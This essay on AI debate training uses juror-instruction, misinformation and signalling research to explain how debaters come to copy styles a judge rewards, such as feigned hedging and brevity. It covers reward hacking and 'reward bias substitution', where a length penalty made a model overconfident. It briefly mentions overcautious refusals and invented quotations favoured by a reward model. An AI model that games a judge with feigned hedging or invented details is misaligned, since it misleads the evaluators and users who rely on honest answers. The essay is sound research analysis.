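Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, showed 335 people a video of a murder trial that hinged on one eyewitness. In the version with strong identification evidence, an officer who did not know which person was the suspect showed the witness eight photographs. In the weak version, the officer knew, showed five photographs, asked leading questions and confirmed the witness's choice. The judge in the video read either the New Jersey instruction or a shorter one based on Florida's.

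The instruction more than halved convictions, but the drop was the same 14 points for strong and weak testimony. The table compares this result with two earlier experiments that Papailiou and colleagues describe. Greene tested the *Telfaire* instruction, an older and more general warning. Pawlenko and colleagues tested a 24-slide lesson on what makes an eyewitness reliable.

| Experiment and guidance | Guilty, strong testimony | Guilty, weak testimony | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
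|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey study, short instruction | 26% | 23% | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| New Jersey study, New Jersey instruction | 12% | 9% | 0.17 | 1.26 |
| Greene, no *Telfaire* instruction | 41% | 3% | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| Greene, *Telfaire* instruction | 7% | 3% | 0.41 | 1.68 |
| Pawlenko, standard instructions | about 30% | about 30% | about 0 | 0.52 |
| Pawlenko, slide lesson | 55% | 16% | 1.12 | 0.43 |

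*Conviction rates as reported by Papailiou and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from them, counting a conviction on strong testimony as a correct acceptance and one on weak testimony as an incorrect acceptance.*

The New Jersey instruction made jurors more skeptical overall, but they still barely distinguished strong testimony from weak. Jurors who heard the short instruction barely did so either. The experiment therefore shows that the New Jersey instruction failed to teach this skill, but jurors had little of it to lose. With about 80 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small improvement. *Henderson Instructions*, which tested the same instruction on 468 participants, also found overall skepticism, although participants' doubts about the identification did not carry over to their verdicts.

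Without the *Telfaire* instruction, Greene's jurors did distinguish strong testimony from weak, convicting far more often when it was strong. Jurors who received the instruction almost never convicted. The conviction rate on weak testimony was already only 3%, so nearly all the verdicts that changed were in cases with a strong witness.

The slide lesson had the effect New Jersey wanted. It raised convictions on strong testimony, lowered them on weak testimony and hardly changed the threshold. The lesson came before the case and seemed to come from the researchers, whereas the judge gave the New Jersey instruction during the trial. Papailiou and colleagues suggest that jurors may take a judge's long warning as a hint that this witness is unreliable, and then discount the testimony without applying the criteria. Length alone could also explain the result, since the New Jersey instruction took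 about 15 minutes to read and the short one about five.

Research on expert witnesses gives the first explanation some support. Papailiou and colleagues cite work by Cutler and others in which an expert called by one side made jurors more sensitive to the quality of an identification, while a neutral expert, such as one appointed by the court, only made them more skeptical. People may examine a partisan's claims more closely and accept a neutral authority's without checking them. If so, a warning from a debate's organizers could make a human judge suspicious of everything, while the same warning from an opposing debater might prompt the judge to re-examine the evidence.

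Papailiou and colleagues also propose that trial judges read the warning to jurors only when the lineup was flawed. That could keep jurors from doubting strong witnesses, but someone has to identify the weak testimony first, and in a debate, deciding which arguments are weak is the judge's job.

### Training people to spot misinformation

Misinformation researchers have had a similar dispute over two online games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, which teach players the techniques behind false news. Most of the original studies asked people to rate news items before and after playing, and several focused on whether players trusted false items less afterwards. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five of these studies and included the ratings of true items.

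Discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations among players and 0.09 in control groups, most of which had played *Tetris*. The difference of 0.08 was not statistically significant (p = .606). But players' tendency to rate everything as false increased by 0.41 standard deviations more than the control groups' did (p = .012).

Some of the original studies found that trust in false items fell more than trust in true ones. That can happen without any improvement in discrimination. Suppose a person believes 95% of true items and 36% of false ones, which gives a d′ of 2.0. If their threshold for believing an item rises and d′ stays the same, belief in true items might fall to 90% and belief in false items to 24%. Belief in false items falls more than twice as much, but only because belief in true items started near its ceiling.

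The choice of test items can also make a game look better than it is. One study's true items included widely reported facts, such as Britain's plan to leave the European Union, while its false items were obscure and made up. Players were unlikely to start doubting Brexit, so the study had little chance of detecting general skepticism. When the true items were as obscure as the false ones, players lost trust in both.

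In contrast, a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos consistently improved discrimination without making people more skeptical overall. Sander van der Linden co-wrote both this analysis and the original studies of *Bad News*. However, Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a further study that collected new data and again found more skepticism with no gain in discrimination.

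The two analyses may disagree on discrimination because five studies could easily miss a small improvement that 33 would detect. Their disagreement on skepticism is harder to explain. The smaller analysis found a clear shift towards disbelief and the larger one found none, perhaps because the larger one covers more kinds of training, including videos.

The content of the training also seems to matter. In a 2020 study by Clayton and colleagues, cited by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, a general warning about misleading posts lowered belief in both true and false headlines. But the full briefing described earlier, on misinformation strategies, made people more doubtful only of false claims. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, found that exercises with feedback made players of inoculation games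 better at telling true from false. A plausible reason is that feedback on true items shows players when they have wrongly rejected one.

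## Why debaters copy whatever style the judge trusts

Feedback can teach people which features go with true claims, but this helps only while those features remain more common in true claims than in false ones. Debaters who train on a judge's verdicts may learn to use the features whether or not their claims are true. In the lease dispute, the judge rewarded "probably" and "roughly", words that a debater on either side could have written.

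The argument that debaters will copy a trusted style has three premises:

1. The judge rewards the style regardless of what the speech claims.
2. The style costs a debater on the false side no more than it costs one on the true side.
3. Training is strong enough to find the style and make it common.

If all three hold, both sides adopt the style, and it stops separating true arguments from false ones.

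Debaters can copy the style a judge trusts without intending to deceive. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, observed that someone who gets an education "need not think of himself as signaling", because the higher wage is reason enough. Likewise, if hedged speeches win more often, training makes them more frequent, whether or not the debater has any notion of what the judge believes. The hedging is feigned in the sense that it comes from reward rather than uncertainty.

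A correction can go past neutral and lead a judge to reward hedging, as happened for some questions in the reward models that Fein and colleagues altered. A written instruction can also create this reward directly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term linguistic reward hacking for responses that meet the literal wording of a criterion but not its purpose. If a judge's criterion is "acknowledges uncertainty", a debater might meet it by adding "perhaps" to a claim.

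### How a bonus for hedging wears out

Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for the best possible result of such training:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. A response with a higher reward becomes more likely, but one that the starting model almost never wrote needs a very large reward to become common.

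Suppose a model initially hedges in 30% of its speeches for the true side and 10% of those for the false side. A hedge then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so a judge is right to count it in a speaker's favour. Now suppose the judge's verdicts add a bonus of 4β to the reward for every hedged speech, and that hedged and unhedged speeches are otherwise rewarded equally.

Since exp(4) is about 54.6, hedged speeches for the true side now have a weight of 0.30 × 54.6, or 16.4, against 0.70 for unhedged ones. Their share rises to 96%. For the false side, the weights are 5.46 and 0.90, so the share rises to 86%. The likelihood ratio of a hedge falls from 3 to 1.12.

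| Bonus for hedging | True-side speeches with a hedge | False-side speeches with a hedge | Likelihood ratio of a hedge | Chance that an unhedged speech is true | Accuracy of judging by hedges alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 3.00 | 44% | 60% |
| β | 54% | 23% | 2.32 | 38% | 65% |
| 2β | 76% | 45% | 1.69 | 30% | 65% |
| 4β | 96% | 86% | 1.12 | 22% | 55% |
| 6β | 99% | 98% | 1.02 | 21% | 51% |

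*An invented example with equal numbers of true and false speeches. The last column is for a judge that accepts every hedged speech and rejects every unhedged one.*

The bonus makes an unhedged speech a stronger sign of the false side. A bonus of 4β multiplies the odds of hedging by 54.6 on both sides, so those odds remain 3.9 times as high on the true side as on the false side. But only 9% of speeches are unhedged at that bonus, so the judge can rarely use this sign.

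Whether a bonus is large depends on β, the strength of the penalty. If the reward is the debater's share of the votes and β is 0.025, a hedge that raises that share by ten percentage points earns 4β. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. A judge's slight preference for hedging can therefore lead debaters to hedge a lot if the penalty is weak.

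### When training stops short

A small bonus makes hedging a better guide to the truth. In the example, a judge who looks only at hedges is right 60% of the time with no bonus and about 66% of the time with a bonus of 1.5β. Accuracy rises because the true side, which hedged more to begin with, responds faster at first. It falls below 60% only when the bonus exceeds about 3β.

Best-of-N selection follows the same pattern. If the judge always prefers hedged speeches, the true side hedges 76% of the time and the false side 34% when each picks the best of four candidates. With 16 candidates, the shares rise to 99.7% and 81%.

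*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found a comparable turning point by experiment. A small reward model, trained on the preferences of a stronger one, chose among responses from a language model. In cases where the selection began to exploit the small model's errors, the chosen responses scored highest under the stronger model when the number of candidates was intermediate. Limiting the number of candidates reduced the damage, but finding the right limit required a trusted score to compare against, which debate organizers lack on hard questions.

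Training also can't reinforce a style that the model never produces. A debater that hedges in 10% of its speeches will hedge at least once in 57% of groups of eight, so training would soon reinforce hedging if the judge rewards it. A style that appears once in a thousand speeches would appear in fewer than 1% of those groups. Hedging and brevity are common in ordinary writing, so a debater is likely to produce them often enough for training to reinforce them.

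The style that emerges depends on the judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained against a small judge became long-winded and repetitive, and the same tricks worked less well on a stronger judge.

### Why costless words carry little information

Economics is most useful for the second premise, that a style is no harder for the false side to use than for the true side. Economists call messages "cheap talk" when the sender faces no direct penalty for sending them and the listener can't verify them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an informed sender whose message influences a receiver's decision. They showed that the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and that messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

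*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a small example. An adviser knows a number, which is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and wants the listener to settle on a figure 3/16 higher. If the listener believed every report, an adviser who knew the number was 0 would report 1/4, which is only 1/16 from the adviser's ideal. Exact reports therefore can't be trusted. But the adviser may still honestly report whether the number is in the lower or upper half, as long as 1/4 is likely enough compared with 0, and 3/4 compared with 1/2.

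A debater's interests don't overlap with the judge's in this way, because the debater is rewarded for winning regardless of which side is true. Wolitzky notes that cheap talk reveals nothing when there are two possible decisions and the sender always prefers the same one. If one wording gave a better chance of winning, debaters on both sides would use it, and the judge would learn nothing from it.

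This result assumes that the judge understands how debaters behave and adjusts. A judge that stays fixed throughout training, like the one used by Kenton and colleagues, keeps rewarding hedges after they stop being informative. The employers in Spence's model eventually correct such mistakes because they see how productive each worker is, but a debate judge may never find out which side was right.

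### When a style costs the false side more

Spence's model shows how a signal can stay informative even though everyone wants to send it. Workers are worth either 1 or 2 to an employer who can't tell them apart. Getting y units of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else.

The less productive workers skip the education if 2 − y\* < 1, and the more productive ones get it if 2 − y\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y\* is between 1 and 2. The employer can then identify the productive workers by their education, even though in this example it teaches them nothing. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from that choice.

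To add such penalties to the hedging example, suppose an opponent quotes every hedge as an admission of weakness, and that this reduces a debater's bonus for hedging by 3β on the false side but not at all on the true side. The net bonus is then β on the false side and 4β on the true side. Hedges appear in 23% of false-side speeches and 96% of true-side ones, so the likelihood ratio rises to 4.1, higher than before training.

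If the attack imposes a penalty of 3β on the true side and none on the false side, the hedging shares are 54% for the true side and 86% for the false side, so hedging becomes a sign of error. To keep a judge well informed, a style has to carry a larger penalty for the side that is wrong than for the side that is right.

The count of days in the lease dispute is a costly signal in Spence's sense. The debater on the true side only has to count the days, while the other has to give a false figure that anyone with a calendar can check. The signal works only if the judge or the opponent does check. A judge that distrusts explanation and trusts words like "probably" has therefore replaced a signal that was hard to fake with one that takes almost no effort to fake.

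The spread of language models offers a partial test of this theory, because they made polished writing easy to produce. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints and 28,000 peer review reports. They found that language model use reversed the relationship between complex writing and paper quality, bringing in many manuscripts with elaborate language and weak substance. In hiring, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters most, which made the letters less informative.

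AI tools that make writing easier don't necessarily make it a worse signal of the writer's skill. According to *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an Empiricrafting podcast about a forthcoming paper by Bo Cowgill, the effect depends on who benefits more from the tool. If skilled people gain more than unskilled people, their writing may distinguish them more clearly than before.

### When the style measures skill at gaming

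Speakers can also differ in how readily they change their style to please a judge. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) separates a person's natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging, from their gaming ability, which is how easily they can exaggerate that action. As the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, the observed action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

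Frankel and Kartik (2020), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use a simple version of the model that makes the loss easy to calculate:

x = η + mwγ

Here x is the amount of a style that the judge observes, η is the natural amount, γ is gaming ability, w is the weight the judge gives the style, and m measures how easy the style is to manipulate. If η and γ are unrelated and vary equally, and m is 1, then natural differences account for all the variation in x when w is 0, half when w is 1, and a fifth when w is 2. A judge in the model therefore does best to commit to a smaller weight than the data seem to justify.

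The signal stays informative as long as natural differences between speakers are large compared with the differences that gaming adds. If all speakers were equally good at gaming the signal, each would exaggerate by the same amount and the judge could subtract that amount. Debate training can come close to this case, since one model often plays both sides.

The two sides have equal gaming ability in the hedging example too, because training multiplies each side's odds of hedging by the same factor. The information disappears instead because a speech either contains a hedge or doesn't, so once both sides hedge in close to 100% of speeches, the true side has no room to stay ahead. Frankel and Kartik list a limited range of actions as a separate source of lost information. A judge that counted hedges might preserve more of the difference for a while, but would also reward debaters for adding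 more of them.

Evidence from schools shows that gaming does not always make a measure worse. *Stakes and Signals* compared similar Brazilian students who took the same test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or for admission to top universities. The higher stakes widened the score gap between rich and poor students, which suggests that wealthier students prepared for the test. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at college.

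One possible explanation is that preparing for a test takes some of the same abilities as succeeding at college. In a debate, the judge wants to know which answer is true. Either side can be assigned the wrong answer, so a debater's skill at pleasing judges is no evidence that their answer is right. The Brazilian result would carry over to debate only if learning the rewarded style also improved the arguments, for example by making debaters look for real weaknesses in their own case.

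### What an opponent can expose

Debate differs from a job application because the opponent has a reason to expose a false signal and can tell the judge that a hedge is insincere. But a debater can make the same accusation just as easily, without proof, against someone who is honestly unsure. If the judge believes such accusations, training will make them common on both sides, and debaters will be penalized for expressing honest doubt.

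An opponent does better by attacking the claim behind the style. If one debater says "roughly two months", the other can give the two dates and ask the judge to count the days. Wolitzky distinguishes cheap talk from models of hard information, in which the facts limit what a sender can present. The false side can't answer with a correct count of 60 days, because there are fewer than 60 days from 3 July to 31 August.

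Having two speakers does not by itself make them honest. Wolitzky describes a case where two speakers both tell the truth because the listener responds to any disagreement with a decision that both dislike. A standard debate has no such decision, since one side's loss is the other's win, and the two sides disagree from the start.

### Terseness

If a judge rewards answers simply for being short, the debater arguing for the false side gains an advantage. That debater loses very little by being brief and may even benefit, because every added step gives the opponent something to refute. The debater arguing for the true side loses more, because the omitted reasons would have survived the attack.

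Another turn can change this, because the opponent can ask for reasons. A debater with a sound argument can give them, while one without has to invent some or refuse. Being brief is then safer for the true side if the judge treats a missing explanation as a weakness. A judge that has learned to dislike long answers may not treat it that way.

Another argument is that brevity shows confidence. *Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) describes countersignalling, in which the best senders avoid a signal that average ones use. In its example, weak, average and excellent job applicants are worth 400, 700 and 900 to an employer. Average and excellent applicants both have good grades, and weak applicants would lose more than they gain by lying about theirs. The interviewer also receives a reference from a former boss, which is always good for excellent applicants, always bad for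 weak ones, and equally likely to be good or bad for average ones.

Suppose the interviewer expects only average applicants to mention their grades. If weak and excellent applicants are equally common, an average applicant then gets 700 by mentioning them and an expected 650 by staying silent. An excellent applicant gets 700 by mentioning them and 900 by staying silent. If the references for weak and excellent applicants are wrong a quarter of the time, an excellent applicant's expected value from staying silent falls to 712.5, which is still more than 700.

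Without the reference, the interviewer could not tell the excellent from the weak among the silent applicants, and each would get 650. Feltovich and colleagues require that the receiver have extra, imperfect information about the sender, and that the sender not know exactly what it is. In their experiment, people playing excellent senders learned to stay silent when such information existed and almost never did when it didn't.

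A debate judge's extra information would come from partly checking the answer itself. A debater whose answer is easy to confirm could be brief, while one with a correct but difficult answer would need to explain it. The brief answers would include both the most obviously right and the most obviously wrong, so the judge would have to check them rather than rely on length. A judge that rewarded brevity would penalize the difficult correct answers.

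### Hedging

A hedge gives the opponent a concession to quote, which can hurt an honest speaker as much as a dishonest one, and perhaps more, since the true side has stronger evidence to be sure about. A hedge also protects the false side somewhat. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers cases between cheap talk and fully verifiable claims, where misrepresenting the facts carries a penalty. If a judge punishes wrong claims more when they are stated flatly than when they are hedged, adding "probably" reduces the penalty for the false side and gives the true side no such benefit.

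Some hedges are harder to fake because they state what the answer depends on. In the lease dispute, the true side could write that the notice was late unless the landlord received it by 2 July. This doesn't weaken its case, because the letter arrived on 3 July. The false side's equivalent hedge is that the notice was in time provided that the landlord received it by 2 July, which concedes the case. A judge that rewards such conditions only when it can check them is rewarding content, but if it rewards the word "unless" itself, debaters will soon add a lot of irrelevant conditions.

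### Small concessions

Conceding a point seems to hurt a speaker's case more than hedging does. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that a concession can be credible even from a speaker who always wants the same outcome, provided that the speaker has information on more than one dimension, so that a statement that helps on one hurts on another. In one of their examples, a defence attorney admits that the defendant behaved badly in one respect to persuade some jurors about another.

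Wolitzky works through a simpler case from their research, in which a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. The seller gains nothing by lying about which product is better, since praising one implies the other is worse. An honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer also benefits.

This exception offers little help when the judge has one question to answer. In any stable arrangement, every message a debater uses must give the same chance of winning, or the debater would switch to the best one. So if the judge's decision depends only on how likely the answer is to be true, no concession can give the judge information about that likelihood that affects the verdict. Wolitzky also questions how robust these arrangements are, because a slight preference for one message could upset the balance. Training might amplify such a preference.

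How much a concession weakens a debater's case depends on what the debater concedes. The false side in the lease dispute could admit that the tenant's letter was badly written, because that has no bearing on the deadline. But it would lose if it admitted that July has 28 days left after the 3rd and August has 31. A judge that gives the same credit for any admission would teach debaters to make trivial ones.

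### A show of impartiality

A debater can also claim to have no stake in the result or present its speech as a neutral survey. The claim is false for both sides, since both are rewarded for winning, and neither loses anything by making it. A judge who knows that both want to win may still learn something from what they say. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018) studies senders whose aims everyone knows, and starts from Chakraborty and Harbaugh's proof that such senders can sometimes inform. But the information in those models comes from statements that trade one advantage for another, and a claim of neutrality involves no such trade.

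A balanced survey weakens a debater's own case more if it includes the best argument for the other side. A debater defending the false answer can avoid this by presenting a weak version of that argument, such as mentioning that "some people count the days differently" and leaving out the count. A judge who reads only that speech can't see what is missing. The opponent can supply the count in the next turn, and the judge can then check it without deciding which debater sounded fairer.

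## When suppressing one cue makes models exploit another

A developer who notices debaters imitating a trusted style can stop rewarding it. But the debaters are still rewarded for winning, and the judge probably responds to other cues too. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when correcting one bias leads a model to exploit another. In their main experiment, a length penalty made a language model's answers shorter, but also more confident and less often correct.

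### Why the pressure moves

A model can switch from exploiting one cue to exploiting another only if the reward has more than one bias. Rewards usually do, since Fein and colleagues found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence all persist in strong reward models.

The biases also have to be connected. For example, hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it. If the penalty is eight points per 100 tokens, a ten-token hedge lowers the score by 0.8 points, in addition to whatever a reward model already deducts for sounding unsure. A developer who adds the penalty only to reduce padding therefore also increases the reward for sounding certain.

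Such cues are hard to remove cleanly because they are partly informative. The human choices used to train a reward model don't show whether people liked a long answer for its length or its content, and many different reward functions fit those choices equally well.

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether length was linked to sycophancy in 14,375 replies by eight models. The models were replying to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour replies that flatter the user. But the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on the same posts showed no reliable link with length, so the connection depends on how one measures sycophancy.

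Image classifiers show a similar pattern. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Li and others in which training a classifier to ignore one misleading feature made it rely more on another.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO, which reinforces the higher-scoring responses in each group. The scores came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied. The researchers subtracted a penalty for length:

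reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each setting, using different random seeds. At λ = 8, a response gains four points by being 50 tokens shorter. Each run lasted 600 steps on general requests from the UltraFeedback dataset.

The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, where a model has to supply its own answer and state the probability that it is right. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. To measure sycophancy, they challenged the models' answers to other questions and counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

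| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
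| Correct answers that became wrong after a challenge | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

*From Lamparth and colleagues. Figures for the trained models are averages over four runs. Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a right answer comes with higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative.*

Training without a length penalty (the λ = 0 column) left confidence, calibration and accuracy on both tests almost unchanged, and responses became slightly longer. Reinforcement learning on this reward model made the model overconfident only when the researchers added the length penalty.

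At λ = 8, the penalty shortened responses by 17% compared with λ = 0. TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, and stated confidence rose by four. Both changes were statistically significant, but the size of the accuracy drop is uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy was 29% to 52% at λ = 8, compared with 53% to 58% at λ = 0. At λ = 4, most of the changes were in the same direction but too small to distinguish clearly from chance with four runs.

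MMLU accuracy did not fall, so the model had not become worse at everything. A developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the penalty had shortened the answers without harming the model. Sycophancy showed no consistent trend, even though shorter replies tended to be more sycophantic in the Reddit data. A correlation between two cues therefore doesn't guarantee that suppressing one will change the other.

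### What caused the fall in accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as pressure moving from length to confidence. This is plausible because, in tests by Fein and colleagues, the reward model nearly always preferred a direct wording of a correct answer to a hedged one.

The figures support only part of this explanation. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. Accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence rose by four, so about four fifths of that growth came from additional wrong answers. The rise in confidence can't by itself explain the loss of accuracy, because stating a higher probability doesn't make a model worse at trivia.

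The length penalty may have harmed accuracy directly. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that a simple length penalty often lowers the performance of reasoning models, even when the reward also depends on correctness. The reward in the Llama experiment had no separate term for correctness, so it offered less protection against this drop in performance.

Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the reward model relied more on confidence in the trained models' responses. They suggest comparing responses to the same prompt and checking how the score varies with confidence, with length held constant. They also did not measure whether the length penalty made the models refuse more questions. Another useful experiment would penalize length and also remove the reward for confidence. If accuracy still fell, the length penalty itself would be the more likely cause.

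### Sorting the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a model optimized against the original reward with one optimized against the corrected reward. They ask whether true quality rose or fell, and whether any misleading cue changed other than the one the correction targeted.

| True quality | No other cue changed | Another cue changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
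| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

*The classification by Lamparth and colleagues, with some labels simplified.*

When quality is measured by TriviaQA accuracy, the penalty of 8 counts as harmful substitution. This label depends on what changed, not why, so it applies even if the penalty reduced accuracy directly.

"Overcorrection" here means only that argument quality falls while every cue except the suppressed one stays the same. The judge in the lease dispute overcorrected in the broader sense, but the case would not belong in the table unless debaters were trained against that judge. If those debaters then hedged more, wrote less and gave worse arguments, the result would count as harmful substitution, because length had changed as well as confidence.

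The classification also depends on which cues the researchers measure. If they had recorded only length and accuracy, the same experiment would have looked like overcorrection. They must then decide which cues are irrelevant to quality, because changes in a relevant cue don't count as substitution. They treat stated confidence as irrelevant, although at λ = 0 it predicted fairly well which answers were right.

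Overcorrection in the narrow sense can have two causes. The correction may be too strong, or it may have removed something that helped the reward model recognize good answers. Only the first is easy to fix. Lamparth and colleagues propose testing weaker versions of the correction. If one of them produces better answers than no correction at all, the original was too strong. If none does, the cue probably carried useful information.

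### Why a fixed test set can't tell them apart

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, as in RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish whether the correction succeeded, led the model to exploit another cue, or overcorrected. They construct cases that have identical test results but different outcomes after training.

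A simplified version uses a reward that adds up three features of an answer: length, confidence and quality. Each is measured in standard deviations, and the developer cares only about quality. The correction deletes length from the sum. Because the three features are unrelated in the test set, the correction appears to work perfectly there: the reward no longer depends on length, and it depends on confidence and quality as much as before.

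The effect of training depends on how the features go together in the starting model's own answers. Under the formula for the best possible result of training, rewarding one feature also raises any other feature that correlates with it. If the features follow bell curves and β is 1, rewarding length changes average confidence by the correlation between length and confidence, written ρ(length, confidence). Deleting length from the reward undoes that change:

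change in confidence = −ρ(length, confidence)

change in quality = −ρ(length, quality)

Four starting models then produce four outcomes.

| ρ(length, confidence) | ρ(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
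| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

*An invented example, adapted from the proof by Lamparth and colleagues. Confidence and quality are unrelated in all four starting models. Changes compare training on the corrected reward with training on the original one.*

In the two middle rows, the starting model's longer answers tend to be less confident, so the original reward for length kept confidence down. Confidence rises once the correction removes that reward, even though the reward for confidence itself doesn't change.

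All four cases share the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test scores are identical. Adding test questions or knowing the true quality of every test answer would not help, because the missing information concerns the model that developers are about to train.

The result assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting model. If they did, a developer who knew β could weight each answer by exp(reward/β) to estimate what training would produce, though the estimate would be poor if training favoured answers that the starting model rarely writes. The proof also assumes that training reaches its mathematical optimum, which real training only approximates. The bell curves simplify the calculation, but Lamparth and colleagues note that the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

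The theorem shows that misleading cases exist, but not how common they are. Fixed tests do have some predictive value, though a good score doesn't guarantee success. In a 2025 study by Wen and others, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, the rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the results of optimizing against it was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for a common form of reinforcement learning.

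Tests that only check rankings can also miss changes in the size of score differences. If a correction halves every difference between scores, the reward model still ranks all the answers in the same order, but training behaves as if β had doubled, so the trained model changes less. A developer could mistake this weaker optimization for the removal of a bias.

### What published corrections measured

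Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in rewards or in preference training. None reported enough evidence to show strict success, which requires that answers improve and other cues stay unchanged.

Quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works. One is the paper by Bu and colleagues, where quality fell with Bal, the correction that balances the training data. This could be overcorrection or harmful substitution, since nobody measured whether Bal's shorter answers had also become more confident or more sycophantic. Twelve other works reported better answers after optimization but tracked too few other cues. The remaining 13 did not measure or isolate the correction's effect on an optimized model's quality.

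The survey found no recorded failure in 25 of the 30 works. Many of those corrections may have worked, and a contaminated success can still be worth having. But none of the 30 works measured the optimized models' confidence, the cue that changed in the Llama experiment.

For two of the five works, the evidence of failure comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. In one test, they used the calibration method that had nearly eliminated the overall correlation between length and reward. Each of five reward models picked the best of 64 answers to general prompts, with and without calibration. In a length-adjusted comparison, the calibrated picks won between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time. Calibration made the picks significantly better for two reward models and significantly worse for two others, but all the differences were small.

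The other test used the method developed by Fein and colleagues to remove an internal direction for length. This improved the picks of four reward models, with win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%, but worsened those of AllenAI's model, which had a win rate of 46.2%. Neither test measured other cues, so the failures could be overcorrection or substitution.

### Testing after optimization

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on answers from a model optimized against it. Best-of-N selection or a short training run is enough for this optimization, with the uncorrected reward as a comparison. Developers should measure true quality and, at a minimum, length, confidence and sycophancy. They should also report how widely the scores vary before and after the correction, and repeat the test with at least two unrelated starting models.

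The paper proves that these measurements are enough to sort the outcomes in its table. The proof is short because the measurements also define the categories. The measurements are hard to obtain because a developer needs a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of misleading cues. If the measure of quality comes from a judge with the same instructions as the one that gave the reward, it may share that judge's blind spots.

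No list of cues is complete, so Lamparth and colleagues say that even a broad test can establish only "no substitution within the measured panel". *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) presents a method for five cues: length, paragraphs, word overlap, exclamation marks and bold text. It notes that how well the method generalizes to other biases is unclear. A developer who tracked only those five cues would not have noticed the change in confidence.

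Earlier findings suggest some cues to add. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miao and others that used the same form of length penalty with different models and a different reward model. Late in training, the models began to refuse requests too cautiously, though the study did not compare the number of refusals with an unpenalized model's. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy audited the reward model from the Llama experiment and found that it favoured invented supporting details and made-up quotations from named officials. A debater that could no longer win by writing at length might turn to inventing details and quotations instead.

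### How far this carries to debate

The training experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and it had no opponent. In a debate, the other side could challenge a confident mistake, which might make overconfidence a losing strategy, but only if the judge checked the challenge.

A length penalty deducts the same amount for every token, whereas a skeptical judge can excuse a long argument when the length is necessary. But warning a judge about one cue may also change how it treats several others, so the warning's effects could be harder to predict than a penalty's.

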